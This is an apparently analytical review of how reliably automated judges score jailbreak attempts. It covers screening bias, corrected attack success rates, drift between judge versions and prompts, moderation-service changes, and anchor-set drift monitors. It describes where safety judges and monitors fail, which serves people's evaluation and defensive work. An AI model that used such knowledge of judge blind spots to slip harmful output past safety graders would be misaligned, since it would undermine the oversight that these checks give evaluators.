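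People rated 1,437 of the responses harmful and 5,205 harmless, so only about 22% of the screening judge's flags were correct. (The paper gives the percentages the other way round, as 78% harmful. The counts must be right, because the paper also says that the number of responses falls steadily from rating 1 to rating 5.)

Any judge applied to a safe target can have precision this low because harmful responses are rare. If three of 10,000 responses are harmful, a judge that catches all three and has a false positive rate of 0.1% will also flag about ten harmless ones, so its precision is 23%.

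The researchers then tested four other judges (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3) on 2,746 of the labelled responses. Half the responses for each combination of attack and target were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Many of the judges' accuracies were close to that, and they depended on the attack and target together. With direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% of Gemma-27B's. Judges did slightly worse on the smaller targets, and accuracy also varied by category of harm and by request.

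Each combination has about 137 responses on average, so each accuracy has a margin of error of roughly 8 points either way. The gap between 45% and 58% is therefore only moderately strong evidence of an interaction, especially since the researchers chose it as an illustration.

A different cutoff would not have fixed the problem. The researchers measured how well the judge's scores ranked responses using the AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful response higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives .5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On Llama-3.1-8B's responses, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from .48 for the GCG-REINFORCE attack to .64 for the GCG attack. If severity alone had caused the judge's low accuracy, its scores would still have ranked the responses well.

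### Optimisation, corrected rates and agreement

Among the labelled responses, human ratings of harm did not clearly rise as the attack was optimised. Judge scores did not rise consistently either, and the responses did not become easier to judge. The researchers suggest that attacks mainly stop the target from refusing and do little to make its answers more harmful.

Because people labelled only flagged responses, this result is little evidence of how well the attacks worked. Suppose an attack starts with 5 flagged responses per 100 attempts and ends with 50, and 22% of the flagged responses are harmful throughout. The average rating of flagged responses stays flat, but the number of harmful responses rises tenfold, from about 1 to 11.

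The researchers corrected the attack success rate (ASR) by multiplying it by the judge's precision. In their main example, Best-of-N had the highest ASR before the correction and the lowest after it. This is strong evidence that false positives can change how attacks rank, but the corrected ranking is less certain. Multiplying by precision is appropriate when a search stops at the first flagged response. If 90% of requests receive a flag and 30% of flags are correct, the corrected ASR is 27%. But if each of those requests had five flagged responses with independent errors, the chance that at least one was harmful would be 1 − .7⁵, or 83%, and the ASR would be 75%. Best-of-N can collect many flags per request, so the correction may understate its ASR.

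The researchers also recommend collecting several flagged responses per request before counting the request as broken, because more flags make it more likely that at least one is genuine. As with the three-flag rule above, the benefit depends on how often the judge repeats its mistakes on the same request.

Adding judges did not solve the problem. The researchers measured agreement with a concordance score, 1 − H(p), where p is the share of judges that flag a response and H(p) is the binary entropy, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). With four judges, the score is 1 when all agree, .19 when they split three to one, and 0 when they split evenly. On several requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were mostly wrong. Their average score did not clearly correlate with human ratings either.

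JudgeStressTest, one of two datasets released based on these results, contains 971 responses that at most one of the four judges classified correctly. If these came from the 2,746 balanced responses, they are 35% of that sample. If each judge were right 55% of the time and erred independently, the expected share would be about 24%, so the judges seem to have shared some errors. A test that left out one judge at a time also suggests this. The accuracy of one left-out judge fell from .54 to .17 on responses that all the other judges got wrong.

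ReliableBench keeps the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate. Average accuracy on these was 70%, compared with 57% on all 100 (or 53%, according to a figure caption). The researchers used the same labels to choose the requests and measure the improvement, so accuracy on new responses would probably be lower. The ASR on ReliableBench also leaves out the requests that are hard to judge, so a target could be weak on those and still look safe.

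### How far the "coin flip" claim holds

The researchers conclude that judges in adversarial tests do little better than a coin flip. That is true of their sample, but they labelled only responses that a screening judge had flagged, which lowers measured accuracy. A judge identical to the screening judge would flag every labelled response. If half of those responses were harmful, it would be right exactly half the time, however well it handled the responses that the screen had removed.

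The effect is weaker for judges that only resemble the screening judge. In this invented example, a search produces 10,000 responses, 300 of them harmful.

| | Responses | Flagged by the tested judge |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged by the screen | 240 | 216 |
| Harmless, flagged by the screen | 760 | 532 |
| Harmful, not flagged by the screen | 60 | 30 |
| Harmless, not flagged by the screen | 8,940 | 89 |

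If people label only the 1,000 responses that the screen flagged, the tested judge is measured as catching 90% of the harmful ones and clearing 30% of the harmless ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, is 60%. Over all 10,000 responses, it catches 82% of the harmful ones and clears 94% of the harmless ones, so its balanced accuracy is 88%, although only 28% of its flags are correct.

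Studies that didn't use a judge to choose their responses found much higher accuracy, including for some of the same judges. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras and colleagues found accuracies of 92% for Llama Guard 3 and 83% for the HarmBench classifier on the original responses. Mu found 88.3% for the HarmBench classifier on 400 responses. Gao's precision and recall measurements imply a balanced accuracy of about 91%, though on data that favoured the classifier.

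The low accuracy seems unlikely to have come from the screen removing easy refusals. The smaller of Mu's two datasets contains no refusals, and 22% of its responses are harmful, the same share as in the labelled responses from *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Judges' accuracy on it still ranged from 85.5% to 95.2%. Balanced accuracy, a fairer measure when most responses are harmless, was about 82% for the judge with the lowest accuracy and 94% for the one with the highest.

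Screening probably explains much of the low accuracy, but these comparisons don't prove it. Mu's dataset came from a single target, and most of the judges were different. The human criterion in *A Coin Flip for Safety* may also have differed from the judges' criteria, since some judges might reasonably rate an answer as safe if it gives a little information with many warnings. To settle the question, researchers would need to run the same judges on a random sample of responses from the same attacks.

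The claim is more accurate when a team uses a second judge to confirm the successes that an attack loop reports, which is a common practice. A judge has already flagged all of these responses, so they are the same kind of sample that *A Coin Flip for Safety* studied. Its results suggest that the second judge would often fail to separate real successes from false ones, and that people would need to read at least some of the responses.

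The study also cannot show how much harm the screening judge missed, because nobody labelled the responses it had cleared. The researchers sensibly left these out, since almost all were probably refusals or irrelevant text, but labelling a random sample would have set an upper limit on the rate of missed harm. If people read 300 randomly chosen cleared responses and found none harmful, then probably fewer than 1% of all cleared responses would be harmful. In a search with 10,000 attempts per request, however, a rate just under 1% could still mean nearly 100 missed responses for each request.

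## Severity shifts between versions of a judge

An attack success rate (ASR) can change between two rounds of testing because somebody replaced or edited the judge. The most careful measurements of such changes come from judges of essays and research proposals. Evidence on harmful text comes mainly from moderation services, whose providers have sometimes changed the model without notice.

### What can change

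A judge's verdict depends on the model's weights, the settings it runs under, the judge prompt, and the rubric or policy in that prompt. Any of these can change while the judge's name stays the same. With a hosted model, the researcher controls the prompt and rubric, but the provider controls the weights and many of the settings, such as numerical precision. If two hosted versions give different scores, researchers can't be sure that a change in the weights caused the difference.

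Researchers can often choose a judge's temperature. In Sunkavalli's essay study, raising it from 0 to .7 moved no judge's average by more than 9 points on a 1,000-point scale, although it caused 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated runs. Temperature can still change an ASR if the scoring rule depends on repeated calls. Monteuuis and colleagues, for example, required every call to flag a response.

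A new prompt can change the judge's severity, and a new policy can change both its severity and its criterion. When the criterion changes, correcting for severity cannot make success rates from before and after the change comparable.

Finally, a provider can withdraw a model. Claude Sonnet 4 stopped accepting Sunkavalli's requests partway through the study, after it had scored the Portuguese essays but not the English ones. A withdrawn judge's saved verdicts remain usable, and its successor can rescore the same responses. But the old judge can't score responses from newer attacks or targets, so the two judges can be compared only on responses the old one scored before it was withdrawn.

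### A shift, a new order or a loss of resolution

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) models a judge's score as s = g(w·z + b), where z is the judge's assessments of an item on several criteria, w is the weight of each criterion, b is a general tendency to score high or low, and g converts the total into the reported score. A change in b moves every item's score in the same direction. A change in w can reverse the order of two items, and a flatter g gives different items nearly the same score.

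In this invented example, a judge with severity 0 scores three responses, and a new version then replaces it. The reordered version ranks the mildest and middle responses in the opposite order.

| Chance of a flag | Harm level −2 | Harm level 0 | Harm level 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 12% | 50% | 88% | 50% |
| Severity raised to 0.5 | 8% | 38% | 82% | 42% |
| Reordered | 50% | 12% | 88% | 50% |
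| Resolution lost | 45% | 50% | 55% | 50% |

The rise in severity lowers the flagged share from 50% to 42%. The other two changes leave it at 50%, so a judge can change without changing the ASR. On a well-defended target whose responses all resemble the mildest one, the old version would flag 12%, the reordered version 50%, and the version that lost resolution 45%.

Researchers can largely correct a uniform shift in severity by changing the cutoff. If the new version ranks responses differently, they have to rescore the responses, because two that used to have the same score may now have different ones. If a judge gives almost every response the same score, no adjustment will help, and researchers need a different judge or prompt.

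### Twelve judges of essays

Sunkavalli's August 2026 audit is the most complete study of version changes so far, although it covers essay scoring rather than harm. Twelve models from four providers scored 2,377 essays. Of these, 1,400 were in English and 977 were Portuguese practice essays for a Brazilian national exam, with up to 200 points for each of five skills. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and tests before collecting the data.

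Severity on the Portuguese essays spanned 219 points, from Llama 3.3 70B at 30 points above the human marks to Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 189 points below, although all the judges' scores correlated about equally well with those marks. Differences between essays written to the same prompt accounted for 56.7% of the variance in single scores, differences in severity between judges for 16.7%, disagreements between judges about particular essays for 14.3%, and repeated runs for 7.8%.

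Two trained people had marked each English essay, and their averages differed by about 1% of the score range. The spread among the 11 models' averages was 15% to 33% of the range. A spread across 11 models will naturally exceed a gap between two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the models' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times as large as the people's.

Five of the comparisons each paired an older and a newer model from the same provider as judges. The table gives the results for the Portuguese essays. A negative change means the newer version was more severe. Weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

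| Replacement | Change in average score | Correlation with human marks | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | .51 → .51 | .32 → .36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | .51 → .53 | .36 → .25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | .55 → .56 | .36 → .35 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | .47 → .50 | .18 → .33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | .50 → .53 | .38 → .38 |

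Sunkavalli used a permutation test to check whether chance could explain the changes. If the judge's version made no difference, an essay's old and new scores would be interchangeable. The test randomly swaps these scores many times, each time recording the largest average change among the five pairs. All five real changes were larger than 99% of these maxima.

The shift in severity from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 was about 1.6 logits. A harm judge that became more severe by that amount would flag 26% of the three responses in the invented example, down from 50%. This only illustrates the size of the change, because nobody has shown that these models shift equally far when they judge harm. The Rasch model also fitted the essay data poorly, so Sunkavalli relied mainly on plain averages.

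Sunkavalli had predicted "silent drift", meaning that a new version would change severity while its agreement with people stayed the same. This prediction failed. No pair met the standard for unchanged agreement, a difference in weighted kappa of less than .02, and kappa clearly changed in four of the five pairs. But weighted kappa is sensitive to severity. Correlations, which are not, changed by at most .03, and Sonnet 4.6 correlated slightly better with the human marks than 4.5 did, despite scoring 133 points lower. A team that monitored only correlations would have missed the drift.

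For one of the four pairs with English data, the direction of the shift also depended on the language of the essays. Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than Sonnet 4.5 on the English essays, by an average of about 3% of the score range, but lower on the Portuguese ones. The other three pairs shifted in the same direction in both languages. The English results call for some caution, because rewording the English rubric changed the judges' order of severity considerably, while rewording the Portuguese rubric barely changed it.

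Sunkavalli also tested a prediction about whether correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with people. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest swap was .029 on the kappa scale, well below the .107 that chance could produce. The test could detect only swaps larger than about .11, so smaller real swaps remain possible. It also ranked judges, not the writers they assessed, so it doesn't show that a severity shift would leave a ranking of targets unchanged.

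### What calibration repaired

Sunkavalli then tested corrections on the same data, in analyses that were not originally planned. With no correction, a judge's typical error (root mean square) on the Portuguese essays was 191 points. Subtracting each judge's average offset, estimated from 10 essays with human marks, reduced the error to 167, and using 100 essays reduced it to 160. A straight-line correction reduced it to 154. Most of the remaining error comes from disagreements about particular essays, which an offset can't remove.

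The correction worked better for a pass rate, which resembles an ASR, than for individual decisions. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%, so it understated the pass rate by 55 percentage points. After an offset correction based on 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. The pass rate was then only 6 points too high, although 26% of the decisions were still wrong.

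Correcting each version separately also removed the false trend between versions. Without the correction, if a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its pupils would have seemed to get worse by 133 points. After correction with 100 calibration essays per version, the average false change was −0.1 points, and 95% of single calibrations came within 13 points of the truth.

Sunkavalli also tested a simple monitor in which both versions score the same 20 essays. It detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 5%. Detecting the 19-point shift between the Opus versions took about 100 essays. The whole study cost about $460 in model calls.

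A single offset per judge does not always correct for severity, because severity can vary with the quality of the essay. On two of the four sets of English essays, every judge was relatively generous to weak essays and harsh on strong ones. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. All the judges ran on a single hosting platform, so the differences between versions may partly reflect how the platform served each model.

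### Frozen versions of open models

Zhang and Yang removed the uncertainty about weights by using open models, which they could download and freeze. In their October 2026 study, an older and a newer version from each of three model families scored machine learning research proposals. Human reviewers had already rated the proposals and identified their defects. The researchers used a calibration set of 48 proposals, including 12 sound and 12 flawed ones, and a wider pool of 220 to 300.

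The changes below are in standard deviations of the scores, and a negative change again means the newer version was more severe. The last column gives the rank correlation between two scorings of the pool by the same version, with the old version's value first.

| Replacement | Change, calibration set | Change, wider pool | Rank correlation, old with new | Rank correlation, same version twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
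| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | +.31 | +.33 | .61 | .70, .68 |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | −.30 | −.11 | .51 | .70, .82 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | +.65 | +.45 | .18 | .34, .76 |

Replacing the Qwen judge mostly shifted scores uniformly toward leniency, while replacing Gemma 3 with Gemma 4 changed the order of the proposals. Gemma 4 scored the weakest third of proposals .80 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 did, and the strongest third .43 higher. These changes partly cancel, so the average score moved little, and the confidence interval for its change includes zero.

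Mistral's scores no longer distinguished well between proposals in the newer version, which gave 93% of them the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each one, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. It failed to convert its assessment into a useful number. A harm judge could fail in the same way by describing the dangerous details correctly and then giving every response a 3.

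Changing the temperature did not help, but paraphrasing the rubric raised the standard deviation of the newer Mistral's scores from .31 to .53, still below the older version's .94. On a separate set of code reviews, its scores still distinguished good code from bad. The loss of resolution therefore depended on the combination of model, prompt and material.

The researchers also tested whether versions differ because one knows more about the subject. They gave both versions the same short list of facts about each proposal. As a placebo, they used lists of general facts about the research area, with nothing about the proposal itself. The real facts narrowed the gap between versions by .06 standard deviations, which could be due to chance, while the placebo narrowed it by .11 to .17. Any effect therefore seems to come from adding a list rather than from its content.

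Lists of known defects looked more promising at first, but a planned replication with the Mistral pair found no benefit. The lists of real facts touched on only about 5% of the defects reviewers had identified, so the experiment doesn't rule out that better information would help.

Zhang and Yang also tested two pairs of hosted models, whose weights they could not freeze. GPT-5.5 was more severe than GPT-5.4, by .45 standard deviations on the calibration set and .73 on the wider pool. DeepSeek's larger V4 model was more lenient than its smaller one by .42 standard deviations. The calibration set also understated how often the two GPT versions disagreed about accepting a proposal, which was 12.5% of the time on that set and 33% in the pool.

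Of the ten replacements in the two studies, five made the judge more severe and five made it more lenient, though the average change for Gemma is uncertain. These results contradict the common assumption that newer judges are harsher. Sachdeva and Boudol's finding that severity tends to rise with capability is therefore a poor predictor of how any single upgrade will change severity.

Red teamers also cannot assume that a shift measured on essays will go in the same direction on harm ratings. A model that becomes more critical might give essays lower scores but flag more responses as harmful, so its severity would rise on the essay scale and fall on the harm scale.

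### Upgrades without gains in accuracy

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) reports a seemingly different result. It compares neighbouring models in two series: four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. In 18 tests, the judges chose the better of two answers, and the researchers measured how often the choice matched the reference label.

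Accuracy improved reliably only when model size increased from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and only on two of the three datasets. On one of those two, it rose from 46% to 62%. No new MiniMax release changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points, and none of the nine MiniMax tests was statistically significant.

A judge's severity can shift a lot while its accuracy stays the same. A judge that scores everything lower still prefers the same answer in each pair, so this kind of test can't detect a uniform shift. Accuracy also shows only the net effect of an upgrade. If a new version corrects 40 mistakes and makes 40 new ones, its accuracy is unchanged, but 80 verdicts are different. The smallest dataset had 419 examples, so the tests could also have missed real gains of a point or two.

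Sunkavalli disagrees more substantially with Zhang and Yang about calibration. Sunkavalli used 100 essays to remove almost all of the average shift. Zhang and Yang fitted a straight-line correction to 24 proposals from their calibration set, and it failed for both pairs they tried. For Qwen, it overshot, turning a gap of .18 standard deviations into one of .20 in the opposite direction.

Part of the explanation is how the studies chose their calibration material. Sunkavalli drew essays at random from the same collection as the test essays, whereas Zhang and Yang deliberately included clearly sound and clearly flawed proposals. When Zhang and Yang refitted the correction on 40 proposals drawn at random from the pool, it typically removed about three quarters of Qwen's average shift. For Gemma, even 80 random proposals usually weren't enough, because that replacement had changed the order of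 the proposals. In both studies, most disagreement about individual items remained after the correction.

Red teamers who calibrate a new judge should therefore use a random sample of the kind of responses it will score. A set of only plain refusals and obvious successes would be easy to label but unrepresentative.

### Edits to the judge prompt

Changing a judge prompt can greatly change the scores a model gives to the same outputs. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, a paper from ICLR 2026, ChatGPT scored eight saved outputs from Gemini under three versions of a judge prompt. The average score, out of 10, was 0.0 under the first version, 8.0 under the second and 10.0 under the third.

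Under the original prompt, ChatGPT marked all eight outputs as breaking the required format, and under the later prompts it marked none. The jump in average score from 0 to 8 therefore looks like a change in criterion. The further rise to 10 could be a change in severity, but average scores aren't enough to tell. Eight outputs are too few to estimate the usual size of such effects, and the task concerned format rather than harm.

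The paper advises against pooling scores from different judge versions. Averaging all three sets of scores would give 6.0, which isn't close to the result under any of the prompts. Researchers who edit their judge prompt halfway through a red-teaming study would have the same problem unless they rescored the earlier responses.

### Moderation services and safety classifiers

The best-documented changes to a harm classifier are those to Perspective, a free toxicity-scoring service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied it, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models, sometimes for red teaming. Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing a full record of changes or letting users stay on an old version. It had good reason to retrain, since slurs and coded language change,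 but as a result, scores from different years were not comparable.

Pozzobon and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured such a shift by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 text fragments published in 2020. The number of fragments above the toxicity cutoff of .5 fell 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676. (The published figure of 49% doesn't match these counts.) The average score fell from .29 to .19.

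About 10,000 fragments went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way. A rise in severity produces this one-sided pattern. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark. Even a shift in one direction can change rankings, because it most affects models with many outputs near the cutoff.

Jigsaw is closing Perspective at the end of 2026, after which nobody will be able to reproduce or check its scores. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can run a new classifier on those texts and compare its scores with the saved ones, but this only compares the classifier with the version of Perspective that produced them.

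General-purpose models have shown similar changes in content moderation. *Watch Your Language* (2023) had the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 apply online communities' rules to the same comments with the same prompts. *SLM-Mod* (2024) used the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o for a similar task. The last column shows the implied change in the number of flagged comments, which is proportional to recall divided by precision.

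| Replacement | Recall | Precision | Implied change in flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, March → June 2023 | .63 → .40 | .75 → .83 | about −43% |
| GPT-4o, May → August 2024 | .56 → .45 | .74 → .76 | about −23% |

Both newer versions found fewer rule-breaking comments but were right more often when they flagged one. A higher cutoff for flagging would have the same effect, so a rise in severity is the simplest explanation. The implied changes are rough because recall and precision are medians or averages over many communities. In the GPT-4o comparison, the August version did not flag 2,166 comments that the May version had correctly flagged.

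Users of commercial moderation services often can't tell which model version they are using. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) compared the documentation of five services, from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw. Only Google's documentation identified the underlying model version, and only Google's and OpenAI's gave a model date.

A new version can also cover different harms. *A Comparative Benchmark of a Moroccan Darija Toxicity Detection Model* (2025) used OpenAI's moderation service under the name "omni-moderation-latest", which doesn't identify a fixed version. According to OpenAI documentation cited in the paper, the new model had more detailed harm categories and better-calibrated probabilities than earlier ones. Extra categories can broaden the criterion, and recalibration changes what a cutoff such as .5 means. Either change could shift the ASR of a red team that kept its old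 cutoff.

### Graders in system cards

AI companies publish safety results for new models in system cards or model cards. The results usually come from automated judges, which the companies call graders. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) warns that policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare its results with scores from earlier cards. It also merges the separate evaluations for hate and harassment into one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) repeats the warning.

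Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* says that its results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards because its automated evaluations now produce fewer false positives and false negatives. Fewer false positives would lower the measured violation rate and fewer false negatives would raise it, so a reader who knows only that both fell can't tell which way the scores moved.

OpenAI includes earlier models in the tables of its new system cards, which allows a comparison under the same grader. But it tests the latest versions of those models, which may differ from the versions it tested at launch. If a model's score differs between two system cards, the model, the grader, the policy or the test set may have changed.

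Changes to a grader matter most in jailbreak tests with many attempts. In its July card, OpenAI counts the target as successful only if it withstands every attempt, and warns that with many attempts, both the grader and the target have to be robust. OpenAI calls the results "directional rather than definitive". Because false positives accumulate over repeated attempts, even a small improvement in the grader could look like progress in the target.

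A change in the evaluation pipeline can also prevent a company from checking its own forecasts. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated how often the model would produce disallowed content in real use. By July it had changed the procedure too much to compare those estimates fairly with what happened after release.

After OpenAI updated some of its alignment evaluations, it added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions to an appendix of the September card, so one model has results under both versions. But the difference between the two sets of results combines changes in the tests with any changes in the graders. Scoring the same saved responses with the old and new graders would show how much of the difference comes from the graders.

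## Detecting drift and linking scores across versions

An anchor set is a fixed collection of responses to rescore whenever the judge may have changed. Because the responses don't change, any change in their scores beyond run-to-run noise must come from the judge or the software around it. If an attack success rate (ASR) falls while the anchor scores stay the same, the target or the attacks probably changed rather than the judge.

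Examining boards rescore old answers for the same reason. In the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US survey of what school pupils know, scorers mark a pool of responses from an earlier year alongside the new ones, according to NCES, the federal statistics agency that runs it. *Investigating the Effectiveness of Equating Designs for Constructed-Response Tests in Large-Scale Assessments* compared ways of putting two written tests on one scale. The bias was much larger when the tests shared questions but nobody rescored the old answers.

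### How human raters drift

Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated the severity of essay raters in five successive periods and found that it drifted towards the average. They also tried giving raters feedback through team leaders, but the comparison with a control condition failed, which they attributed to contamination at the team-leader level.

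Raters can drift in their accuracy and their use of particular score categories, as well as in their severity. Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007) looked for all three kinds of change in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition*. Each examination essay had only one rating, which made raters hard to compare, so experts chose benchmark essays, agreed on scores for them, and circulated copies to all the raters during live marking. Language model judges can change in the same ways. The newer Mistral version, for example, used the scale differently, giving 93% of research proposals the same score.

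Drift often has little effect on a large examination. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that raters became slightly more severe on some essay traits and moderately more lenient on others, with a cumulative effect of less than one point on scales that span hundreds of points. However, *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) tracked individual raters of a national English examination from 2002 to 2014 and found that their severity and consistency were not stable from year to year. A red team with a single judge is like an examination with a single rater, because there are no other raters whose drift could offset that judge's drift.

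### Choosing the anchors

Anchors should cover the harm levels, attacks and harm categories that the judge will encounter in use. They should include a larger share of borderline responses than the real data does, because verdicts on plain refusals and obvious successes rarely change. Verdicts on the anchors will then shift more than the attack success rate does, so researchers need to weight each group of responses by its share of the real data.

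| Group | Share of anchors | Share of real responses | Change in share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1/3 | 80% | 0 points |
| Borderline | 1/3 | 15% | −30 points |
| Clear successes | 1/3 | 5% | −3 points |

In this invented example, the judge flags 11 points fewer of the anchors, but the change in the ASR is only −4.65 points.

Choosing anchors by the old judge's own scores is risky because an unchanged judge can then appear to have become more severe. Suppose 1,000 responses include 50 that the judge always flags, 100 borderline ones that it flags half the time, and 850 that it never flags. One scoring produces about 100 flags. A researcher picks 50 flagged and 50 unflagged responses as anchors, and the same judge scores them again. This time it flags only about 39, because about 25 of the flagged anchors are borderline and roughly half of those are not flagged again, while hardly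 any of the unflagged anchors are newly flagged.

In *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) simulated this problem for human scoring under 78,750 combinations of conditions. A paired t-test, the standard test for a change in average, raised far too many false alarms when the sample held equal numbers of responses at each old score. It worked well when the sample matched the natural distribution of old scores. Their remedy is to score the responses twice on the first occasion and compare the new scores with the second set, separately for each original score. False alarms then fell to about 2%. In the example above, the old judge's second scoring would also produce about 39 flags, so the comparison would show no drift.

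A team can apply this remedy only while the old judge still runs. It also doesn't help if the judge always gives the same output the same score, because the second scoring repeats every mistake in the first. Choosing anchors by human label avoids the problem in both cases.

The old judge's saved scores are enough to detect a change, but deciding whether the new version is better or worse requires human labels. The labellers should work from the written criterion without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the team should then freeze both the labels and the criterion. If someone later revises the labels to suit a new policy, the team should keep the old ones.

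Rescoring makes sense before every round of testing and after any known change to the model, prompt, rubric or settings. Hosted judges also need checks in between, because a provider may change them without notice.

### How many responses a monitor needs

Suppose n anchors each have an old and a new score. Let d be the smallest average change worth detecting and s the standard deviation of the paired differences. The average difference then has a standard error of s/√n. A two-sided test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the observed average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of an alarm, the true change has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that line, so d = (1.96 + 0.84)s/√n. Solving for n gives

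n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² s²/d²

With s = .30 and d = .05 on a scale from 0 to 1, n is 7.84 × .09/.0025, or about 280 responses. Detecting a shift of .10 takes only about 70 responses, and detecting one of .025 takes about 1,130. Sunkavalli's monitor worked with 20 essays because most of the shifts were large.

For yes-or-no verdicts, s depends on how many verdicts flip. If a share b changes from flagged to unflagged and a share c changes the other way, then d = b − c and s² = b + c − (b − c)². With b = 6% and c = 1%, the ASR falls by five points and the monitor needs about 210 responses. With b = 12% and c = 7%, the ASR falls by the same amount, but the monitor needs about 590 responses because the extra flips increase s.

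The value of s should come from a trial with two different versions or judges. Reruns of a single version would make s too small, since versions also disagree about particular responses. Reruns are still useful for measuring how much results change when the version stays the same. When Zhang and Yang replaced one Qwen judge with the next, 37% of the top-ranked 30% of proposals changed, only 12 percentage points more than when they reran the same version.

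The US survey uses the same paired statistic with a looser threshold. NCES's *t statistics* describes an alarm at 1.5 standard errors, which should wrongly flag about 15% of questions when samples are large. After an alarm, scorers stop until their trainer and supervisor have agreed on a plan. The looser threshold is sensible where a false alarm causes only a pause and a missed shift could distort a national trend. In the example above, it would reduce the number of responses the monitor needs from about 280 to about 200.

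A judge can drift without triggering the monitor's alarm. With 280 anchors and a standard deviation of s = .30 in the score changes, the 95% interval around the average change is about .035 either way. A team that reports no alarm should also report this interval.

### Tests that stay valid under continuous checking

A team that tests an unchanged judge every week for a year, with a 5% false alarm rate on each test, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) presents a monitor that a team can check after every score without raising the overall false alarm rate. The monitor also tries to distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the system it evaluates.

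Li considers a company that monitors its chatbot's quality. A cheap judge scores every answer, a stronger judge scores a sample, and a statistical test on those scores, the main monitor, raises an alarm when quality drops. If the strong judge becomes harsher, the main monitor may blame the chatbot. Li therefore adds a set of human-labelled anchors. At regular intervals, the current strong judge scores one anchor at random, and the monitor records the gap

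g = (y − h + 1)/2

where y is the judge's score and h is the human label, both from 0 to 1. The baseline q is the average gap for the original judge over all the anchors. New chatbot answers never enter this calculation, so a change in the chatbot can't affect it.

The test works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. An imaginary stake starts at 1, and each anchor multiplies it by 1 + λ(q − g) to detect a harsher judge, or by 1 − λ(q − g) to detect a more lenient one. The size of the bet, λ, depends only on earlier anchors. If the judge hasn't changed, the multiplier averages 1, so the stake doesn't tend to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, however often anyone checks. Five rubrics and two directions require ten separate stakes, so a threshold of 10/0.1, or 100, for each stake keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below 10%.

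If a harsher judge puts every gap .05 below the baseline and λ is 1, the stake grows by 5% per anchor and passes 100 after 95 anchors. Noise in real gaps usually slows this growth.

If only the main monitor raises an alarm, the verdict is that the system changed. If the anchors also trigger an alarm within W items after the main one, the verdict is that the judge changed. The waiting period matters because a harsher judge can set off the main alarm before the anchors provide enough evidence to trigger theirs.

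Li tested the method on 1,498 chatbot answers and 1,498 summaries, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the original strong judge. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items and a change after item 300. In one test, the more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced the original judge, and in another, the original judge received a stricter prompt. The monitor had 200 anchors and scored one after every five items, with W set to 300. Each row below covers 60 runs in which only the judge changed.

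| Change | Material | Range of average shifts across rubrics | Blamed on judge | Blamed on system | No alarm | Median delay (items) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Chatbot answers | −.01 to +.07 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 498 |
| New model | Summaries | +.03 to +.07 | 50 | 0 | 10 | 555 |
| Stricter prompt | Chatbot answers | −.15 to +.03 | 57 | 3 | 0 | 370 |
| Stricter prompt | Summaries | −.23 to −.10 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 205 |

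In another 60 runs per dataset, the judge got the stricter prompt and the system also got worse. The monitor identified the judge change in 53 of these runs for chatbot answers and in all 60 for summaries. (The paper's text gives 240 out of 240 for summaries, but its table contains 120 runs.) The monitor isn't designed to detect both changes at once, so after a judge alarm, a team can't trust the main monitor in either direction until the team re-establishes a baseline.

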